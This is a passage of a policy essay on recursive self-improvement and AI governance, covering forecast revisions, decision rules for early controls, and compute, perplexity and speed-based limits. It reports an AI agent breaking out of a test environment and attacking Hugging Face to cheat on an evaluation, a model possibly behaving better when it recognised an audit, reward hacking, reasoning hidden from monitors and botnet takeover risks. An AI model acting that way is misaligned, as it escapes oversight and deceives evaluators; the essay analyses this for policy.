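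The essay also predicted that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. The first prediction has come true. Klainerman reports that in September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

An event horizon can be gentle. Someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, the point past which they can't turn back. By the same reasoning, calm daily life is no evidence that people can still turn back from AI self-improvement.

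The smooth curve is a weaker reason for calm. If capability grows exponentially, it multiplies by the same factor in the next ten years as in the last ten, so people who coped before have some reason to think they will cope again. But Altman also imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. The growth rate would then be rising, and past adaptation would be a poor guide. His example of successful adaptation is the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, which took generations. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Altman's essay does put solving alignment first in its plan, but it gives no reason to expect a solution in time.

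### What a fast laboratory cannot hurry

Amdahl's law applies to whole societies as well as to research projects. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four for research and eight for trials and official review. If AI cut the research time to zero, the drug would still take eight years. Anthropic notes that, however intelligent AI becomes, people would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and couldn't hold an election before the constitution allows it.

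Some of these delays could shrink. Anthropic expects AI to make clinical trials more productive and robotics to advance soon after full RSI. Altman describes robots that dig up minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, though people might have to build the first million conventionally. Industry could therefore speed up years after AI research does.

In the meantime, most people might notice little. If AI research ran at ten times its normal speed, it would make forty years of progress in four. Activities carried out entirely in software, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, could change almost as fast as the research. Some harms could therefore arrive well before the cures, and the institutions that would have to respond are among the things that change slowly.

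### Checking the forecast in *AI 2027*

The prediction sense of "singularity" implies that forecasts should fail as AI passes human ability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed forecast to check. In its scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, the single year the team considered most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later.

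*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the calculation behind it. The paper assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long people alone would need for each later step, with no increase in training compute. It then shortens those times using an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the number of weeks people would need without AI to match one week of software progress with it.

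| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Multiplier | Time people alone would need for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

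The 19-year step would take nine months at 25 times human speed and four weeks at 250 times. The speed rises during the step, so the median dates for its start and end are four months apart.

The forecasters have since estimated, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that real progress was 58 to 66 percent of the forecast pace, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario had been right about coding automation in early 2026 and roughly right about how far Chinese models would lag, but wrong to expect China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Its largest error was about how much public attention AI would get.

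In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues rated AI's effect on research as further behind the scenario's schedule than their other measures. METR then published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. If METR is right about that and about how much of the speedup AI caused, AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). This reversal within three months came more from a new measurement than from any change in the laboratories.

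AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Other forecasters made similar revisions, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive that year.

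The scenario's forecast of technical progress was too fast, but it stayed close enough to be useful for more than a year, even allowing for some generous grading. Its worst misses were about governments and the public, which people found hard to predict long before AI. None of this suggests a point beyond which people cannot predict, but the scenario's takeoff begins in 2027, so its boldest claims remain untested. The original intervals, which give some idea of where prediction would fail, span one year for a superhuman AI researcher, about seven for a superintelligent one and more than seventy for superintelligence. If that is right, people would lose the ability to predict gradually rather than at a single point.

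### What the word does to policy

In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Altman said that week, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Musk agreed. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the AI had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself. OpenAI had been able to shut it down. No measurement could settle this argument, because the two sides meant different things by "singularity." If the singularity arrives gradually, as Altman believes, any new ability can count as a sign of it.

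On Ord's curve, the first year of acceleration is easy to miss, but people could still lengthen the generation time long after it, for instance by requiring a review before each training run. The word "singularity" also suggests a single, clear date, which may lead officials to wait if they think it lies ahead, or to conclude that controls are pointless if they hear it has passed. Ord remarks that futurists often use the word with "an almost mystical undertone", which makes both mistakes easier.

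Defenders of the word "singularity" can reply that milder terms hide the urgency. An official who hears that progress is "exponential" may assume there will be time to adjust, as there was with computers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the usual long deliberation and slow trial and error may not be possible. Dramatic language also doesn't have to produce fatalism. Hastings-Woodhouse writes of a threshold and a point of no return, but insists that people can choose not to cross it. The warning is important, but "rapid takeoff" also conveys it, without implying a date or an infinity.

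A rule needs something that people can measure, and even an intelligence explosion can be defined in measurable terms. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, defined it as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. About 53 percent of respondents thought this was at least as likely as not.

AI R&D acceleration is more useful for policy because it can show a small change early. METR has already estimated it at one company, though only roughly and with the help of private data. However, definitions of it differ. *AI 2027* compares software progress with and without AI, while METR compared the overall pace of improvement with the pace in earlier years. Because training compute also drives progress, software progress must more than double to double the overall pace. A law that applied when AI made progress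 "twice as fast" could therefore take effect much earlier under one definition than under the other.

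## Should controls come early, or wait for clearer evidence?

People who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree about when to restrict it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the right answer has changed since 2023. When people proposed a pause that year, he saw little use for the extra time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares trying to fix their alignment problems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In September 2026 he called for slower progress, writing that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer and that researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

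### Two years to pass a law

Suppose a law takes two years to go from proposal to taking effect. If AI progress speeds up tenfold, those two years bring as much progress as twenty did before. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes automated laboratories that do two years' work in two weeks. At that pace, about a century's worth of work would be done before the law took effect. If companies instead released one moderately better model a year, she thinks there would be plenty of time to make laws.

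Governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design legal authorities, as the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*. If they start only when the risks are unmistakable, the best time to act will probably have passed. Institutions are also bad at anticipating exponential growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year.

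Governments can move much faster in an emergency, though. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as Goldstein recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But a department can lawfully give such an order only if a legislature has already granted it the power. The order also restricted who could use finished models, not how fast the company built the next ones. If officials want power over AI development in a crisis, a legislature has to grant it beforehand.

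### Proof that arrives late

A government that waits for proof of a takeoff may not get it until the takeoff is well under way. Measurements over a limited period can't confirm an explosion, and even a simple speed-up takes time to detect. METR published its estimate for Anthropic in November 2026, about a year after the start of the faster period it measured. In the previous section's four-phase example, capability reaches 2,048 times its starting level by the end of the first clearly abnormal year.

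When controls begin depends heavily on the standard of proof. METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A government that wants to act when progress has doubled in speed would have acted already if it only needed 2 to fall inside the interval. If it required the whole interval to lie above 2, it would have to wait for a central estimate of about 2.5.

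The obvious objection is that this argument would also have justified controls in 1965, when Good wrote about a future takeoff and nobody could rule one out. Controls at that time would have been absurd. John Thickstun, a computer scientist quoted in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), notes that people have for years used each generation of models to help write code for the next. Attempts to have models improve AI systems brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. In his view, AI's help with AI research is not in itself a sign of a coming explosion.

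This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of proof as a reason to act. But the argument that proof would come too late is only a reason not to demand certainty. Weaker evidence can still change how likely a takeoff seems, and there is far more of it now than in 1965 or 2023.

### Flaws that pass to successors

Some mistakes may be impossible to undo. Ord warns that a single AI system with aims of its own could deliberately corrupt every later system. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) could also speed up capability development more than safety research or public understanding.

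The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the value of learning from weaker systems first. The OpenAI agents that carried it out hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet. If capability had jumped straight to that level, people would have had no less harmful attack to learn from first.

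Suppose each new generation of AI has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that its developers miss and its successors inherit. The chance of at least one such flaw is 4 percent after two generations and 22 percent after twelve. Twelve generations might take twelve years at human pace and one year at machine pace.

But slowing down lowers the risk only if people use the time to improve their checks. Without better checks, twelve slow generations between today's AI and superintelligence carry the same 22 percent risk as twelve fast ones. If better checks cut the risk to 0.5 percent per generation, the total falls to about 6 percent. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think the work may take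 decades. If they are right, a short delay would help very little.

Controls can also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock note that regulations tend to last, and that the US Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. They also think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. Still, a legislature can repeal a bad law, even if slowly, whereas a loss of control over AI might be permanent.

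### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that affects any new technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Supporters of early controls warn that the power to steer AI could disappear quickly. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that governments can enforce limits because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to get harder as chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

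Better algorithms also weaken controls based on training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train will take 10^24 in about four years. If efficiency improved ten times as fast, the same drop would take five months. A regulator that watched only the largest training runs could lose track of a dangerous capability within that time.

Opponents can point to early rules that failed because lawmakers guessed wrong. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of the law irrelevant. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training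 run of its base model.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, or write rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. But a flexible definition can leave companies less sure whether a law covers them. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and legislators probably added the fixed figure to reassure start-ups that the law would not apply to them.

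There is a good case for starting early on tasks that governments already understand, such as tracking chips, inspecting companies and protecting whistleblowers, especially since some of these tasks will get harder with time. The case is weaker for detailed rules about the behaviour of models that nobody has seen.

### A decision rule

These arguments have to be weighed against the cost of acting. A simple rule is to act early if:

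p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance of a rapid takeoff, L is the average loss from one if no control averts it, and C is the cost of early control. q is the chance that early control would avert the loss minus the chance that late control would. If early control would succeed 50% of the time and late control 20%, q is 0.3.

Let q be 0.3, the loss 1,000 and the cost 20, in any unit. If p is 0.10, early control gains 30 on average, which is more than it costs. If p is 0.05, it gains 15, which is less. The break-even point is a p of about 0.067, and it moves a great deal when the other numbers change:

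| Advantage of acting early (q) | Loss (L) | Cost (C) | Act early if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 60 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | never |

People dispute every input. Published estimates of catastrophe from AI differ from p, which also includes takeoffs that end well. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, and a 20 percent estimate from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. If one takeoff in ten led to a loss of 10,000 and the rest did no harm, the average loss L would be 1,000. Someone who uses the chance of catastrophe for p must therefore use the full 10,000 for L, or the rule will discount the loss for good outcomes twice.

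The disagreement about L concerns benefits as well as harms. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. As for C, Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed ban would mean forgoing useful AI and the US lead, risking leaks through inspections, and imposing costs on industry. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would misuse the ban.

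The value of q depends on whether controls work and how much harder they get with delay. Someone who thinks a ban would only give the lead to a less careful developer should use a negative q, in which case no value of p can justify the ban.

The rule leaves out the cost of late control. Suppose a government that waits would have to impose emergency restrictions costing 150 if a takeoff began. If early control makes them unnecessary, it saves another 7.5 on average when p is 0.05. The total gain is then 22.5, which exceeds the cost of 20, so acting early becomes worthwhile. Winter and Bullock do expect an unprepared government to regulate more harshly later.

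It also leaves out what a government could learn by waiting. With p at 0.10, acting now brings a net gain of 10. Suppose another year would reveal for certain whether a takeoff was coming, and that control then would still have an advantage of 0.25 over late control. The government would impose control only if a takeoff was coming, for an average net gain of 0.10 × (250 − 20), or 23, so waiting a year would be better. If the advantage had dropped to 0.1 by then, the gain would be only 8, and acting now would be better.

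Waiting a year is unlikely to bring certainty, since even a repeat of METR's study might not distinguish a steady speed-up from a fading one. The advantage of acting early also shrinks faster when AI improves faster. So waiting is most valuable when progress is slow, which is also when early controls are least urgent.

Some scholars treat extinction as an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it would justify any finite sacrifice to prevent it. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits of AI may also be infinite. If both are infinite, the rule can't determine which choice is better. Even with finite numbers, the rule leaves out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it.

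### Would limits miss the danger?

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, objects that intelligence is the wrong thing to limit, because an AI system also needs knowledge and the ability to act before it can do great harm. Much new knowledge comes from experiments, which Luuk assumes take the same time however intelligent the experimenter is.

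In Luuk's simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. A superintelligent agent picks the best one 90 percent of the time and otherwise chooses at random, while an ordinary agent picks the best one 10 percent of the time. The superintelligent agent can be at most nine times as fast as the ordinary one. When each test took a hundred times as long, as in physical experiments, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Making agents wait for permission at certain points in digital work cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Luuk concludes that governments should mainly restrict what AI systems may do and know.

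The result assumes that greater intelligence doesn't speed up tests. Luuk also acknowledges that his bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital fields, and much AI research is digital. Restrictions on what an agent may do can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Even if Luuk is right, his argument is about which controls to choose, and someone would still have to put the permission points in place before a dangerous agent reached them.

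### Cures and competitors

People could die because of a delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. How much a limit would delay a cure depends on the rest of the process. The drug in the earlier example needs four years of research and eight of trials and review, so it takes 8.4 years if AI makes the research ten times as fast. If a limit halves that speed, the drug takes 8.8 years, a delay of about five months. A two-year halt to the research would add the full two years.

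Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He argues that such tools could still transform medicine and science while people remained in control. Nobody knows how much of AI's potential benefit they would deliver. A system that can run a whole research project alone may find cures that a narrower tool would miss, but that independence is part of the combination Aguirre wants to prevent.

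Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, the use of regulation for a company's own benefit. His claim that coordinated pacing can gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage" is unlikely to reassure those critics.

How a limit affects competition depends on its type. Slowing everyone's progress tends to preserve the existing ranking, but capping capability lets rivals catch up with the leader. Costly paperwork hurts small companies most, but not all paperwork is costly. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

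Waiting can entrench the leaders too, because a lead of a few months means a much larger gap in capability once AI does research at machine speed.

### Vinge's case against bans

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He thought each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

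The argument against a ban in one country is strong. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both imposed a ban, but it wasn't enforced elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Goldstein doubts that China would join, and verifying a shared pause would be difficult.

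However, Vinge assumes that the winner of the race would benefit. Aguirre argues that superintelligence would take power from its makers instead of giving it to them. A government that believed this would have a reason to stop even if its rivals continued, and to persuade them to stop too. The difficulty is that each government would have to believe this about its own project.

Believing Vinge's prediction can also help make it true. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If every developer reasons this way, they may all build something that none of them would have chosen.

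In the same essay, Vinge wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions of the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and admitted that the right nudge may not be obvious. His objection applies much more to bans than to other early controls, because a country that requires safety tests or better security against theft may lose a little time but does not leave the technology to its rivals.

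### Four positions and the speed each needs

A steady tenfold speed-up could justify any of the controls people now propose, so the case for them doesn't depend on singular growth. But the main positions assume different speeds.

One proposal is to **prohibit superintelligence until it is safe**. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a statement calling for this on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

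In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell describes the statement's proposed prohibition as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense." In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent agreed that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had agreed.

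Aguirre, who heads the institute, proposes ways to enforce such a prohibition. He would cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, and make them strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. He would also stop development earlier, at autonomous general-purpose AI that matches top human ability.

The case for a prohibition assumes only that superintelligence could arrive before the prohibition's two conditions are met. It doesn't require a rapid takeoff. If nobody can control superintelligence, reaching it slowly is no safer, unless researchers learn how to control it along the way.

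**Limits can depend on evidence**, so that development continues until a measurement shows it has become too fast or too dangerous. OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits on capability takes this approach. Amodei's plan similarly aims to let safety work keep up with capability, and begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies.

This position assumes that AI progress will be fast enough to trigger the limit, by outpacing safety work, but slow enough for the limit to take effect before harm occurs. Suppose a government needs three months to take the measurement and three more to enforce the limit. In that time, AI makes half a year of progress at the old pace, or five years of progress at ten times that pace. In the fast case, the government has to set the threshold for the limit at least five years' worth of progress before the danger point.

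**Governments could build their own capacity without restricting development yet.** Winter and Bullock call this "radical optionality". Governments would protect whistleblowers, pay for independent testing, help companies guard against theft, hire many more experts and require companies to report on their models. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on this, because a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless could still be worthwhile if it might improve such a large transition. They leave out broader emergency powers, which a government could abuse.

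In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark supports their recommendations but doubts that the powers are as mild as they look. He notes that a motivated government can make a modest power much more forceful than its authors imagined.

Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. That possibility justifies starting on the institutions now, because they take years to build. But their plan could fail in a very fast takeoff. Even a well-prepared government would have to agree on restrictions, and if that took two years, AI could make twenty years of progress in the meantime.

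Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer whom Winter and Bullock discuss, favours waiting. Under his "permissionless innovation", governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. This works if progress stays slow enough for ordinary lawmaking to keep up. Winter and Bullock think most people who hold this view quietly doubt that AI will become very powerful. But someone who expects a rapid takeoff might also oppose bans because they agree with Vinge that bans can't work.

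| Position | Restricts development now? | Speed it assumes | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Yes | Any speed that reaches superintelligence before it is safe | Other countries continue in secret |
| Limit on evidence | Only once the evidence appears | Faster than safety work, slower than measurement and enforcement | Harm comes before the measurement |
| Build capacity | No | Transformative AI possible within about ten years | Restrictions take too long to agree |
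| Wait | No | Slow enough for ordinary lawmaking | Progress outruns the legislature |

The positions are partly compatible. Building capacity is the cheapest way to act early, so under the decision rule it can be worthwhile even if a rapid takeoff is unlikely. Governments would also need most of the same staff and information to enforce a prohibition or a conditional limit. Winter and Bullock oppose a prohibition but argue that people who want one should support their measures too.

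Some governments already want to go further than building capacity. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Mark Brakel responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) that countries should also press companies to limit RSI immediately, until research has made it safe. Like the statement on superintelligence, his proposal includes no test for when that research would be complete.

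## What to limit, and what should trigger the limit

A control written in advance has to name something people can measure, or nobody will know when it applies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a serious security risk, but no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The initiative aims to work out risk thresholds with developers and government safety bodies. The institute expects RSI to build up through many compounding improvements, so a single dramatic event probably won't provide the signal.

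Monitoring, coordinated action and a pause can have different triggers. Monitoring is cheap enough to start on an early but unreliable signal. A pause is expensive, and a company that has to stop will dispute the measurement that triggered it, so outsiders must be able to check that measurement. It also matters how easily a company could change the result without making its AI less dangerous.

### Operations in a training run

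California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, meaning the additions and multiplications a computer performs to train one model. Training takes roughly six operations for each combination of a parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and a token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs:

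6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations

If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes nearly four months.

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so a compute threshold gives earlier warning than any test of a finished model. Inspectors can check the figure without seeing the model, because a building full of chips is hard to hide.

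But compute has become a poor guide to capability. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that many took far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

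backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, so counting those stages would not rescue the threshold. The same post calls the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might fit on a cluster nobody is watching. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. In that case a 10^26 threshold would still catch Anthropic's strongest models but miss those just behind them.

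Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25. A threshold ten times lower offsets about two years of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or one year if efficiency grows tenfold annually.

A cap on a company's total research compute would work better than a limit on single runs. Kaplan thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 operations, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. A hundred runs of 2 × 10^25 operations would each fall below that threshold but add up to twenty times it. To enforce a cap on the total, inspectors would need to distinguish research from serving customers. Both can run on the same chips, so inspectors would need the company's records as well as a count of its hardware.

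### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model itself by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For example, probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a geometric mean of 1/4, which gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

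Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity can't be below 1, so these scores must be logarithms of perplexity. If they are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token an average probability of 37 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.761, gave it 47 percent.

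In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to an average probability of one half. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. Another improvement as large as its improvement over GPT-6.2 Astra would bring the loss to 0.703, the upper edge of that range.

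Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be, which he considers part of the case for the measure. Tests can only find abilities that somebody thought to test for, while perplexity may indicate others before reinforcement learning begins. But setting a limit also requires a reason to choose one number over another. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

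Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a broader proposal on November 30. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out its two principles:

1. Limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
2. A developer may pass each capability threshold only after showing that it has enough safeguards.

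Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where to set it, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until companies settle those points, the proposal can't stop a training run.

They would also have to agree how to calculate the score. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. If the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. An outside body could then test every company's models on the same secret text.

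### What a perplexity limit would miss

Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures reported by 凤凰网 to compare OpenAI models by loss and by score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

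| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o1 and o3. Mowshowitz likewise finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have had almost no effect on OpenAI throughout the rise of reasoning models.

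The second drawback is that a company could worsen its score with almost no harm to its product. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer could change how training ends, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token, and still get an equally capable model after reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

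Kaplan's third drawback is that companies would shift their efforts to reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that larger models are better aligned, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for the auditors. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining has its own risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors can read it.

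The first objection is the most serious if the aim is to prevent runaway self-improvement. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find a way to build more capable systems under the same perplexity limit. They still support a limit as a first step that companies could later extend.

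Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models. Capability scores from these tests are harder to manipulate than loss, because a company that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse or cheat on the test. But the scores come later, after the model has learned to use its abilities.

### Limits on speed

A cap on capability can lead to a sudden jump when it ends. If research continues while the cap holds, the company collects better algorithms that it isn't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If efficiency triples every year and the cap lasts 18 months, the company can train with algorithms about five times as efficient as soon as the cap ends. A thief or a rival could use them before then. Moving chips from research to other work has a similar problem, because a company can quickly move them back.

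Ord suggests limiting how much capability may rise in a month. Such a limit would also slow the release of progress stored up under a cap once the cap ended. Anthropic's best internal model scored 175.8 on its index in August 2026 and 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points in three months. At the pace before the speed-up, about 15 points a year, that gain would have taken more than eight months.

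The limit would have to cover models in internal use. Otherwise a company could release slightly better models every month while using a strong unreleased model in its own research. The limit would also have to average over several months, because capability often rises in jumps. The November model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, is more than five months' progress at the old pace.

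Ord also suggests that companies report their generation times. This would show whether the loop is getting shorter, which a capability score can't. Release dates are a poor substitute. If a company starts a new model every month and each takes six months to build, it finishes one every month, but each loop still takes at least six months. A useful report would give the date each model began to help with research and the date its successor did. A company could still choose a flattering definition of "successor", so auditors would need to see the project records.

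Some companies' own rules already include thresholds based on the pace of progress. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a doubling of that pace, but it applies only if AI is plausibly the cause. Whether AI is the cause is open to dispute, since METR could only guess at AI's share of the speed-up. The cause matters for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating, but it matters less to a legislature, which has half as much time to respond when the pace doubles, whatever the cause.

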